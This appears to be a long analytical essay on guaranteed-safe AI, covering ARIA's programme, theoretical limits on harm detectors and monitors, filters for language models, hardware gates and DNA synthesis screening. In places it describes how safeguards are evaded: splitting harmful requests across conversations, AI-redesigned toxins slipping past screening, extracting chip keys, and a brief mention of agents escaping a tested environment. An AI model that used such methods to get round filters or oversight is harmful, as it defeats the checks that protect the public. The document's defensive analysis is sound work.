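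| 5 | Formal rules written by AI, with every part audited by people | AI drafts detailed rules for each industry, and people check them |
| 6 | Comprehensive properties, written by hand with great effort | The tool harms nobody, under a formal definition of harm |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in every context | The tool runs only when its use is acceptable |

Lists of what is forbidden and signed permissions belong at level 3. Arkin's governor is close to level 4 if a neural network identifies the targets. A criminal who tests his own firewall in order to rob a bank has permission, and the test itself harms nobody, so only level 7 would reject him.

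A lower level is sometimes the better choice for an engineer. A proof at level 3 covers less than one at a higher level, but people can already write its specification and check the proof.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funding body, started a programme in 2024 to put guaranteed-safe AI into practice. Dalrymple set it up, and Ammann now directs it. According to its web page, *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million.

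The original plan of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in industry, and so persuade governments and companies to release powerful AI only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so ARIA would stop funding specialised ones. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for this work into verification tools. Ammann's revised programme plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and moved its focus to cybersecurity.

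The tools are meant to let people and AI agents write world models, specifications and proofs together. They include a common language for describing software, machines and random events, and a database that stores a theorem only if its proof passes a check. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the language teams intend to produce a single definition the length of a dissertation. The May plan still presents the toolkit as an aim.

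A team led by the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of how those chains operate. The team is now building and testing AI tools with industrial partners.

ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £20 million call for three to six teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team will attack each finished system, much as the Red Team did in DARPA's helicopter programme. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October 2026 as a cut-off for proposals.

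Ammann's one example of a specification that directly concerns harm is an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. The default is whatever would have happened without the AI, and the drone example shows why this is dangerous. Suppose a criminal gang encrypts a hospital's records an hour before a rival gang would have done so. If the specification compares only the probabilities of losing the records, the first gang's attack passes because it adds almost nothing to the risk. A specification based on Beckers and colleagues' account of causation would count the attack as harm.

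### Whether narrow conditions are enough

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI argue that most systems do not need a general definition of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a specialised system usually has its own definition of safety. A self-driving car must obey traffic rules and avoid collisions, and an AI that searches for new medicines could have a limit on how dangerous its molecules may be. They add that safety can be easier to define for a whole system than for its parts. For example, engineers can define a collision precisely even though nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera.

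Recent work supports this for software. Anthropic's proofs about open-source libraries all used one narrow specification, which rules out many of the flaws that attackers exploit. Ammann's test for viruses is also narrow.

Critics object that narrow conditions leave out the uses people fear most. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* lists this among the common criticisms, as the charge that the approach "does not address the most serious risks". A criminal attacking a bank can choose a tool without a permission check, or remove the check. A general-purpose AI system has no single task from which to derive a condition, and Dalrymple and colleagues accept that such systems may need broad definitions of harm.

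Even a condition that stays in place can fail to prevent harm. Dalrymple and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A testing company might limit its tool to 100 hosts a day as a simple proxy for preventing large-scale damage. Ordinary customers would rarely cause a disaster within that limit, but a capable attacker would choose the 100 hosts whose failure did the most damage.

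ARIA's change of plan supports the objection. According to the programme's page, fast progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". A gatekeeper can protect people from an AI system only if users have to go through the gatekeeper, and anyone with an openly available model can bypass it.

The supporters are right that a permission check can stop an AI agent from using the testing tool to attack a company it has no permission to test, whether the agent has misread its instructions or an intruder has taken control of it. The check works in these cases provided neither the agent nor the intruder can edit the tool or sign permissions. This is a substantial benefit because companies increasingly let agents act without supervision. The check does little to stop a person who controls the software and intends to cause harm.

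### Who should write the conditions

Every use condition involves choices that mathematics cannot settle, such as which default to use in a definition of harm or how much civilian damage counts as excessive. Dalrymple and colleagues think a specification should express society's own limits on risk, ideally reached through collective deliberation. Ammann's plan for ARIA includes research on how to do this, such as ways to combine the preferences of people who disagree or have not fully made up their minds. The goal is to write specifications close to what the affected public would endorse on reflection.

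Governments have not yet set those limits. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) starts its list of gaps in AI regulation with the need to define harms and acceptable risks.

Engineers have to write the formal text, but they are poorly placed to make these choices alone. A company that sells a testing tool gains from a weak condition and bears little of the damage. In Necula's scheme, the person at risk set the policy. Requiring signed permission partly follows that principle, because the owner of each host decides whether to accept a test. But patients who cannot book an appointment during an outage have not agreed to the test, so a health regulator could require extra conditions for hospitals, such as testing only on a copy of the system.

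Laypeople can't easily review a formal rule, but they can judge cases. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to generate examples on which two candidate specifications disagree. One rule for the testing tool might accept a signature from anyone in the company's IT department, and another only from a director. The AI could describe a junior employee who approves a test the day before resigning and ask reviewers whether the tool should run. The reviewers would need to choose some of the cases themselves, because an AI that selected all of them could steer the result.

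## What theory says about detecting dangerous artifacts

After people agree on a use condition and engineers write it down, someone has to find out which artifacts meet it. Computer scientists have proved several limits on how well a detector can do this, but the proofs make assumptions about the detector. Engineers can often avoid a limit by building a detector that doesn't satisfy one of those assumptions, though this involves a trade-off.

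### Predicting harm

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and then does the opposite of what the procedure predicted, so the prediction would be wrong.

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies Turing's halting result to harm. For any program T, one can build a new program that runs T in isolation and erases a hospital's records if T stops. The new program does harm exactly when T stops, so a perfect harm detector could be used to determine whether any program stops. Turing proved that this is impossible, so there is no perfect harm detector.

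Henry Gordon Rice published a more general theorem in 1953. It covers every property of what programs do, rather than of how their text reads, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property. Whether a program encrypts files is one example. It is easy to check whether a program's text contains the word "encrypt", but a programmer can easily avoid using the word.

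Even a very short program can be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, still open in November 2026, is that no such number exists, so certifying the program as harmless would amount to proving the conjecture. Running the program for a million steps did not trigger the forbidden operation.

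These results assume that harm has already been defined, which is itself difficult. They are also narrower than they may seem. Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody could contain a superintelligent machine, because it would be able to run any program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, replies that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is predictable. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs.

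CSER is right about programs whose authors want others to understand them, but an attacker wants to prevent that. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6 per cent performed the forbidden operation. Running each program for 128 steps caught all of them. But an attacker who knows the length of the trial can make a program wait until the trial is over before performing the operation.

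### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

Alfonseca and colleagues expect that, at best, a small rate of error will always remain, but the designers of a checker can decide which kind of error it makes. A checker that accepts only programs with a valid proof of safety, as in Necula's scheme, is sound, meaning that every program it accepts meets the specification. The only errors that undecidability causes in such a checker are refusals of harmless programs, some of them useful.

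Programmers already use tools that reject some harmless programs. Many languages have a type system, a set of rules that rejects programs likely to misuse data, such as by adding a number to a name. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) gives the example of a function that applies its input to itself. The function does nothing wrong, but the type systems in common use reject it. The Linux kernel has a verifier that admits extension programs only if it can prove them safe.

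Every sound checker rejects some harmless program. Pérez-Acle constructs one that searches for a certificate of its own safety that the checker accepts, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. Because the checker is sound, it never accepts such a certificate, so the program searches forever and does no harm. The program is only slightly longer than the checker.

Ordinary programs are easier to check. Pérez-Acle ran all 483,641 valid programs of up to four instructions in a simple language, and his sound methods could determine whether 98.2 per cent of them were safe. Cruder methods reject more safe cases. In a separate test on small machine models, a rule that rejected any model mentioning the forbidden operation accepted 71.9 per cent of the safe models with three states and 47.3 per cent of those with five.

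Better AI reduces needless refusals but cannot eliminate them. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider a system in which an AI proposes answers and a checker tests each one. They prove that if a question is undecidable and the system has any computable limit on its attempts, it will give up on infinitely many problems that do have an answer.

Failing to find a proof of safety or an exploit therefore does not establish whether an artifact is safe. Kang and Kim point out that OpenAI had tested and validated the environment from which its agents escaped in July.

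### Programs with a time limit

Any program's behaviour within a fixed time limit is decidable. An engineer can find out whether a program will do something forbidden within a million steps by running it in isolation for that many steps.

A detector that reads a program's code instead of running it can't be much faster without misjudging some programs or leaving some undecided. Pérez-Acle proves this with a program that runs the detector on its own code and then does the opposite of what the detector predicts. If the verdict arrives well before the deadline, the program has time to make it wrong.

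Every real computer has limited memory, so in principle an engineer could wait until a program had passed through all its possible states. But a program with only 64 bits of memory can have 2^64 states, and visiting them all at a billion steps a second would take about 585 years.

### What a monitor can stop

A monitor avoids some of these difficulties by watching a program while it runs and stopping it just before it breaks a rule. It doesn't have to predict anything. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules such a monitor can enforce if it sees only the steps of the current run. The rule must meet these conditions:

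- Each run passes or fails on its own, regardless of what happens in other runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it.
- Every violation shows up after a finite number of steps.

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property, which means it requires that some specified bad thing never happens. Schneider's example is that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". It starts in the first, moves to the second when the program reads a file, and from then on stops the program if it tries to send anything.

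Access control is also a safety property. "Every customer eventually gets an answer" is not a safety property, because however long a customer has waited, the answer might still come. The requirement becomes a safety property if it includes a deadline, such as ten seconds.

When a monitor can't enforce the intended rule, engineers can substitute a stricter one. For example, a ban on sending data after reading a file prevents a program from passing on a patient's record, but it also stops a program from reading a file of visiting hours and emailing them to a relative.

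In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine Schneider's account by separating actions a monitor can prevent from actions it can only observe. For example, a monitor in a security-testing tool can block a message to a hospital, but it can at most record that a tester has read a report on the hospital's weaknesses.

### Rules that compare runs

Suppose a hospital's program publishes a 0 or a 1 on its website every morning, and today it published a 1. The 1 reveals nothing if the program publishes a 1 every day, but it reveals a secret if the program does so only when the mayor is a patient. A monitor that sees only today's run can't tell these cases apart, because the run is the same in both.

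Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give a general theory of such rules. An ordinary rule is a set P of permitted runs, and a system with the set of runs S obeys it if every run in S is also in P:

S ⊆ P

A hyperproperty is a set H of permitted systems, each described by its whole set of runs. The system obeys it if S is one of them:

S ∈ H

The secrecy condition for encryption is a hyperproperty because it compares what an attacker sees when the routine encrypts different files. Removing runs from a system can break a hyperproperty but never an ordinary rule. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that outputs 0, 1 or a secret bit, chosen unpredictably. The possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is. If a programmer removes the first two options, the system always reveals the secret, even though every remaining run was already permitted.

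A proof made in advance can cover many hyperproperties. Clarkson and Schneider show that if at most k runs are always enough to reveal a violation, the verifier can treat k copies of the system as one larger system and prove an ordinary safety property of it. For the hospital's program, the verifier would combine two copies with different patient records and prove that they always publish the same thing. The number of states grows quickly with k. If the original system has 1,000 states, there are a million pairs of states and a billion triples.

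### Where use conditions fit

The conditions that people might place on a security-testing tool differ in what a checker would have to compare.

| Condition | What the checker compares | Can a monitor of one run enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| The tool never outputs a listed program | The run and the list | Yes |
| The tool sends data only to hosts with signed permission | The run and the permissions | Yes |
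| The tool tests at most 100 hosts a day | All of a day's use | Only if the run covers the whole day |
| The tool's public reports reveal nothing about patients | Runs with different patient records | Only by enforcing a stricter rule |
| The user is only testing security | The user's plan and other possible plans | No |
| The tool harms nobody | What happened and what would otherwise have happened | No |

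Hyperproperties help with the condition about patients' records but not with the user's purpose. A tester and a criminal may run the tool in exactly the same way, so any rule about its runs, even one that compares many of them, has to allow both or neither.

Comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened also means comparing runs, but of the world rather than the tool. A verifier would therefore need a world model that includes the people affected.

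### Filters weaker than the model

Many companies place a filter between users and a language model to block harmful requests before they reach the model or harmful answers before they reach the user. The filter usually has to use much less computation than the model. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, ask whether a good filter always exists when its designers can query the model but not look inside it. They also require the filter to let ordinary requests through.

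Their main result depends on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can lock quickly but nobody can open without a set amount of computation, even with many computers working in parallel. If such puzzles exist, then for some models, a filter that runs much faster than the model cannot tell certain harmful requests from innocent ones, because it doesn't have enough time to work out what the request contains, while the model does.

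The other results make different assumptions. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. A polynomial-time filter has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, and almost any filter a company could run in practice fits this definition.

| What the filter screens | Filters covered | Cryptographic assumption | Special feature of the setting |
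|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | Those much faster than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | None beyond a specially built model |
| Requests | All polynomial-time filters | One-way functions exist | The model shares a secret with the malicious user |
| Requests | All polynomial-time filters | Public-key encryption exists | The model has a public key that the malicious user knows |
| Answers | Efficient filters, even some slower than the model | Time-lock puzzles exist | The measure of harm is also specially built |

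The cryptographic assumptions are unproven, but much of modern security depends on similar ones. The best-known time-lock puzzles would fail against a quantum computer. Ball and colleagues note that newer puzzles rely on a version of learning with errors, which cryptographers hope will hold.

Ball and colleagues prove that no method of building filters without access to a model's internals works for every possible model. They conclude that nobody can make AI safe with such filters, which is a broader claim than their theorems support. They accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way. The theorems don't show how often a filter on an existing model fails, and they don't cover filters that examine the model's internal calculations. A company could also use a filter as powerful as the model, but it would need some reason to trust the filter.

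A proof checker can be far weaker than the AI whose work it checks. These theorems don't apply to it because it can reject anything submitted without a proof, whereas the filters must accept ordinary requests that have none. This approach works only when someone can state the forbidden behaviour formally. In the results about answers, neither the filter nor the model has access to the true measure of harm.

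### Harmless parts that combine

All the detectors so far examine one artifact or one system. Suppose the forbidden item is the string 1011. XOR combines two strings of equal length by writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree:

0110 XOR 1101 = 1011

Suppose one artifact contains 0110 and another contains 1101. XORing them bit by bit gives the dangerous file, 1011. This is a one-time pad, with one artifact as the key and the other as the encrypted file, so if the key is random, neither artifact alone reveals anything about the file. A detector that checks each artifact separately for 1011 will therefore pass both.

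A stricter rule for single strings can prevent this, but it has to be very restrictive. Every four-bit string has exactly one partner that gives 1011 when the two are XORed, so the 16 strings form eight pairs, and the detector has to ban at least one string from each pair. Banning every string that begins with 1 would work, because XORing strings that begin with 0 always gives another that begins with 0. But this removes half of the system's possible outputs to protect a single four-bit secret, and only from people who combine strings by XOR.

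Clarkson and Schneider describe the same problem for a system that splits a secret into k shares and may output one share per run. The rule that it must never output all k shares across all its runs is a hyperproperty. A system can break this rule even though no single run reveals anything about the secret.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, apply the idea to language models. A malicious user can ask for the parts of a harmful program in separate conversations. Each part may have an innocent use, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time has no grounds for blocking any of them. In the extreme case, two permitted answers are enough, because they can stand for 0 and 1 and so encode anything the model can produce, much as repeated queries to a one-bit oracle can determine a whole design.

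Glukhov and colleagues also point out that such an attack works only if the user knows how the parts fit together. Someone who asks for the letters of the alphabet can in principle assemble any forbidden text from them, but would have to know the text already. The risk is greatest when the parts are hard to make and easy to assemble.

The same thing can happen when AI agents with different abilities work together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach a forbidden capability alone, may be able to reach it together. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) reduces the proof to a single rule:

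p₁ and p₂ together give q

Let p₁ be access to patients' records, p₂ be access to the internet, and q be the ability to publish the records. An agent with only p₁ doesn't have q, and neither does an agent with only p₂, but together they have q if they can pass data to each other.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* concludes that a system has no formal guarantee of safety if its builders check only its separate components. That holds if they check that each component can't reach q by itself. If they instead check that no component has p₁, the guarantee carries over to the whole system, because the rule can't operate without p₁. But then the hospital can't let any agent read its records, even one that only books appointments.

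### Checking the whole history

A less drastic remedy is to check everything a user has received, not just the latest answer. A monitor with a complete record can treat many short sessions as one long run. "Never release all the shares" then becomes an ordinary safety property, which the monitor can enforce by withholding the last share.

Checking combinations of answers takes a lot of work. A user who has received 1,000 answers has 499,500 pairs of them and about 166 million groups of three, and the checker also has to anticipate how someone might combine the answers. Glukhov and colleagues consider restricting a model to a fixed list of approved requests and answers, so that its provider could in principle check every combination in advance. They expect that even this could take an unreasonable amount of work, and the restriction would make the model much less useful.

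The record of requests also has to cover everyone who might cooperate. Two people can each request half of a dangerous artifact, or one person can request each half from a different company, in which case neither company has enough of the history to notice. To reduce this risk, companies would have to identify their users, store their requests, and share those records with competitors. For the security-testing tool, the record would include the weaknesses of every hospital that had used it, and anyone who stole the record could use it to attack those hospitals.

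### Limiting the total information

A provider can instead limit how much each user receives, without trying to work out what the answers might add up to. Suppose the secret is a random string of n bits and a user has received b bits in all, with b less than n. However the user chose the questions, the chance of naming the secret correctly is at most:

2^b / 2^n

For a four-bit secret and a three-bit limit, this is one half. For a 1,000-bit secret and a 900-bit limit, it is 1 in 2^100. The guarantee requires no judgment about which answers are dangerous, and it holds however the user combines them.

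It is weaker for real designs, which are not random strings. Someone who already knows most of a design needs only the missing part, and 100 people who pool their allowances receive 100 times as much as one person.

The larger difficulty is that honest users need many bits too. A useful program of 10 kilobytes takes 80,000 bits, while a 100-byte message that breaks into a server takes 800. An output limit low enough to block the message would make a programming assistant useless. Limits suit services that give short answers, such as yes-or-no DNA screening.

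## Machines that check a condition before they act

Anyone who can edit a program can remove a use condition written into it, such as the security-testing tool's permission check. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building the condition into the physical machine that runs a program or makes an object, where it is much harder to remove. Such a machine is called a gate. It checks a use condition before it runs, makes or releases something. The permissive action link on a nuclear weapon is an early example.

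### Provable contracts

Tegmark and Omohundro define a provable contract as secure hardware that checks an action against a formal specification before allowing it. They call a device that operates under such a contract provably compliant hardware. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key and an AI chip that runs only programs carrying a proof. This hardware is supposed to make a breach physically impossible, unlike an ordinary contract, which courts enforce by punishing people who break it.

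A laboratory machine that makes DNA could apply the idea as follows:

1. A researcher sends the machine a DNA sequence, with any evidence the contract requires, such as a signed permission.
2. A sealed control chip checks the request against the specification.
3. If the request passes, the chip signs an instruction to make the sequence. The machine's pumps act only on signed instructions, so if the request fails, nothing happens.
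4. Sensors watch for signs of an intruder, such as an open case or an unusual voltage. If they detect one, the chip erases its signing key and the pumps stop working.

The programmers could then prove this theorem:

For every sequence s, if the machine makes s, then s has passed the check.

The proof assumes that nobody has copied the key or rewired the pumps. Tegmark and Omohundro want proofs that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but they list this as a problem for future research. They also acknowledge that, if keys are erased, a vandal could put a laboratory's machine out of action by setting off the sensors. A gate can also fail because its secret is easy to guess. According to their paper, the code that was supposed to prevent an unauthorised launch of American nuclear missiles was eight zeros for 15 years.

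Tegmark and Omohundro write that provably compliant hardware, together with AI that carries its own proofs, can "eliminate misuse". These measures can eliminate only the misuse that the specification forbids, and only on machines that have the gate. They accept the second limit, which is why they call for global standards. To stop a terrorist from releasing a virus, they propose gates in the AI that designs the virus, the chips that run the AI, the DNA synthesiser and the drones.

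If three gates each miss one dangerous request in ten, and their mistakes are independent, all three together miss one in a thousand. But if they all use the same list of dangerous sequences, a sequence missing from the list gets past all three.

### Whether a machine can prove that DNA is safe

DNA companies make molecules to order from a sequence written in the letters A, C, G and T, and customers receive the DNA within days. Laboratories can also make their own DNA with benchtop synthesisers. Companies that screen orders compare the sequences with those of known pathogens and toxins.

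Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI "bioengineering agent" that would verify that each sequence's risk of harmful applications stays below a conservative limit. Its world model would describe how molecular structures relate to disease. Its specification would require it to reject sequences that could help make pathogens or toxic substances, and to accept those that could improve human health.

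Some genetic sequences have both legitimate and dangerous uses. A laboratory developing an influenza vaccine may need genes from a dangerous strain, and someone else could use those genes to recreate the strain. Whether to fill such an order depends on who placed it, so even a perfect model of biology would not be enough to decide.

Critics doubt that anyone can build the world model. Andrew Dickson raised the objection about simulating a whole human body, and Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that proving DNA safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Biologists do not know what much of human RNA does, and the calculation would also require quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality.

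Tegmark and Omohundro argue that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This argument is reasonable for a computer, which has a finite number of states and a complete description. Nobody has a complete description of the human body, so the lack of a proof that some DNA is safe may only reflect how little biologists know.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a much narrower condition, a synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If L is a list of forbidden fragments, the theorem is:

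For every sequence s, if the machine makes s, then no fragment of s is in L.

Suppose L contains only GTTG, and a customer orders ACGTTGCA. The order contains five four-letter fragments: ACGT, CGTT, GTTG, TTGC and TGCA. GTTG is in L, so the machine refuses the order. The theorem is about text, so its proof needs no biology. Biologists have to write L, though, and if they leave out a sequence, the machine will make it even though the theorem is still true.

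The critics are therefore right about the broad condition, Tegmark and Omohundro's demand that synthesisers not operate without a proof of safety, but their objections do not apply to the narrow condition.

### Ammann's test of cell entry

Ammann's test of whether a virus could enter a human cell lies between these two conditions. For each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, a checker would model a patch of cell membrane with a radius of about 100 nanometres to see whether the viral protein could get the virus inside.

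Because the test would also refuse some gene therapies, Ammann adds a second step. Researchers would look for an antibody that neutralises each protein the test flags, and synthesisers would refuse only the fragments for which they found none. Hospitals could make the antibodies, and a monitoring system would look for the proteins in the environment. Ammann accepts that this is too hard for current technology.

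The guarantee holds only if the model of how proteins interact predicts entry whenever entry is possible, and nobody has yet shown that a model does this for every protein. The test also does not cover toxins, which can harm people without a virus to carry them, or diseases of crops and livestock.

### SecureDNA

The narrow gate is already close to practical use. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (Baum, Berlips et al., 2026) describes SecureDNA, a free screening service whose designers include two of the three inventors of RSA.

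SecureDNA builds its list by cutting controlled sequences into short overlapping fragments and, for some of them, adding altered versions that are likely to work in the same way. It then removes every fragment that also occurs in ordinary organisms or common laboratory materials. If β is the set of controlled fragments, β′ the set of altered versions and α the set of harmless fragments, the list is:

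L = (β ∪ β′) \ α

A customer's sequence may be a trade secret, and the list would help anyone trying to get round it. SecureDNA therefore compares the two without revealing either. It uses arithmetic like the kind that let Alice convince Bob that she knew a secret number:

1. The synthesiser's software turns each fragment into a point P on an elliptic curve, picks a random number b, and sends bP to a key server.
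2. The key server multiplies this point by its own secret number κ and returns κbP.
3. The synthesiser's software removes b, which leaves κP.
4. The database stores κP for every forbidden fragment, and checks whether the synthesiser's value is among them.

The key server sees only a random-looking point, and the synthesiser cannot work out κ. SecureDNA divides κ among five servers, any three of which are enough to answer a request, and changes the shares every week or two. The servers also limit how fast anyone can send requests, so that nobody can reconstruct the list by trying every possible fragment.

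The synthesiser receives a decision and a signed, dated record that the order was checked against a particular version of the list. The record proves that a check took place, but not that the DNA is harmless.

SecureDNA lets a vaccine laboratory obtain a forbidden sequence if the order carries an exemption token, a digital permission signed by the laboratory's biosafety officer. The token works only with a security device or code that identifies the researcher, and each use notifies the head of the laboratory, the officer and the institution's legal contact. The system checks orders against a list of forbidden outputs and checks for authorisation, but it does not assess the researcher's intentions.

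Baum and colleagues state that software alone cannot stop a synthesiser's owner from making controlled DNA. They expect companies to follow the rules because of the law and the risk of being sued. Most benchtop machines do not screen. For these machines, they recommend tamper-resistant hardware that cannot start until it receives a valid screening result, which is essentially a provable contract.

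### Proteins redesigned by AI

A gene is an instruction for making a protein, and the protein's function depends largely on its shape. Different sequences can produce similar shapes, so AI can rewrite a harmful protein's sequence until it no longer resembles any on a list. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether screening software could recognise such proteins. They described the work in a preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, and *Science* published the study in October 2025. According to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*, the team generated about 76,000 versions of 72 harmful proteins and ran them through the software. The software's makers then updated it, and the team repeated the test. The table combines figures from the preprint,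 Science News and eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

| Proteins screened | Software | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Originals | Before the update | Nearly all |
| Redesigned versions | Before the update | About 23 per cent for one tool |
| All redesigned versions | After the update | 72 per cent on average |
| Redesigned versions most likely to work | After the update | 97 per cent on average |

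The 97 per cent figure covers only versions that a computer model predicted were more likely to keep the original's function. If the prediction is right, this is the more useful figure, because a protein that no longer works does no harm. But the team made none of the proteins, so the study did not show which would work. The microbiologist Arturo Casadevall said in Michigan Public's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* (2025) that laboratory work would be an important check, but that treaties against biological weapons might rule it out.

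The researchers and *Science* withheld some of the data and software. A non-profit organisation, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, decides who has a legitimate need for them. Defenders can therefore get details they could not get from Google's zero-knowledge proofs, but only if the organisation judges requests well.

In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested the updated software on short pieces of the redesigned genes. Two of the four tools detected them reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better than the earlier ones. They also cite laboratory experiments with harmless proteins, which suggested that current AI tools may not be able to make proteins that both work and escape the updated software.

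This is good evidence that the updates work against the design tools of 2025 and 2026, but it does not apply to future tools that could design working proteins that barely resemble any known one. Wittmann and colleagues expect software that compares sequences to fail against such tools. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting what a sequence does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. No such system was ready for use in July 2026.

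A gate whose list is out of date can let a redesigned toxin through without violating its theorem, because the toxin's DNA contains no forbidden fragment. Refusing all unfamiliar DNA would avoid this problem, but Baum and colleagues point out that it would ban a wide range of legitimate research.

### False alarms

Few people try to order dangerous DNA. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a large DNA company, told Michigan Public that the company had referred orders to law enforcement fewer than five times in ten years. When real attempts are this rare, even an accurate screening check raises mostly false alarms.

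Baum and colleagues ran more than 150,000 real sequences through SecureDNA. It caught every controlled sequence and wrongly rejected 30 others, or about one in 5,000. They estimate this would mean about four wrong refusals a day worldwide, alongside about 50 legitimate requests for controlled sequences.

Suppose that ten orders a year come from people who intend harm, and that the gate flags 97 per cent of them. About 10 of the year's 19,720 alarms would then be real, so a company that treated every alarm as an attempted attack would wrongly accuse about 2,000 customers for each one it accused correctly.

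If exemption tokens handled all the legitimate requests automatically, about 1,470 alarms would remain, or about four a day, and one in 150 would be real. People could investigate that many, so the tokens are as important as the list in making the gate workable.

A less precise gate would be much harder to run. SecureDNA's figures imply that companies make about 20,000 sequences a day, so a tool that wrongly flagged one in a hundred would raise 200 false alarms a day. A benchtop machine has no expert to review its false alarms, so each one would stop a legitimate experiment.

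If screening detects 97 per cent of malicious orders and ten are placed each year, the chance that at least one gets through in a year is 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 per cent. Screening greatly lowers the risk, but it would not eliminate it even if every company used it.

### Screening rules

The DNA industry began screening voluntarily. *ADAPT*, a 2026 paper proposing a programme to detect AI-designed pathogens, dates the first standards of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, to 2009. Baum and colleagues estimate that the consortium's members make about 80 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA.

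In the United States, a 2024 framework directed researchers with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from companies that screen orders. It called for software that could detect dangerous fragments of 200 letters or more, and recommended lowering that limit to 50 letters by October 2026. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. A Senate bill, S.3741, would make screening compulsory and, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *The Homology Trap* (2026), would also cover benchtop machines. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* calls the industry's current measures uneven and recommends a standard national system that uses AI.

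Under guidance published in October 2024, the UK asks companies to check both sequences and customers but does not require them to. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make such checks a legal requirement across the EU.

If some companies do not screen, buyers can avoid the check without attacking it. IFP, an American think tank, estimates that about 80 per cent of commercial companies have to screen before the risk falls meaningfully, and says this works only while outsiders cannot tell which companies do. If one company in five does not screen, a buyer who chooses at random has a 20 per cent chance of avoiding the check, but a buyer who knows which companies do not screen can always avoid it.

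Sharing records between companies would help detect orders divided among several suppliers. SecureDNA can record which forbidden fragments have been ordered from each supplier without learning the customers' names. It can detect a divided order only if most suppliers use it, and governments may not want to depend on a system they do not control. Its designers based it in Switzerland and developed it with researchers in China, Europe and the United States partly to address that concern.

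### Limits inside AI chips

Tegmark and Omohundro want AI chips to run only programs that carry a proof of compliance. Large language models can't easily meet that requirement, because nobody knows how to prove much about the behavior of models with billions of parameters. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to rewrite the models' abilities as ordinary software, which is easier to verify. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that such software could compete with machine learning at the tasks it does best.

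Dalrymple and colleagues suggest simpler limits that do not depend on understanding the program. A chip could work only in a permitted area, stop after a set time, or respond to a remote switch that slows it down or turns it off.

A time limit could use a counter. The chip starts with an allowance of operations and stops when it has used them up, unless it receives a signed renewal. Its designers could prove this theorem:

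The number of operations performed never exceeds the sum of the allowances in the valid renewals.

The theorem holds at the start, when both numbers are zero. After that, the chip performs an operation only if some allowance is left, and each renewal only increases the total.

A limit on where a chip can run could rely on the speed of light. A server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but never nearer. The proof assumes that the key exists only inside that chip. Someone who extracted the key could answer from a computer near the server while the chip was on another continent.

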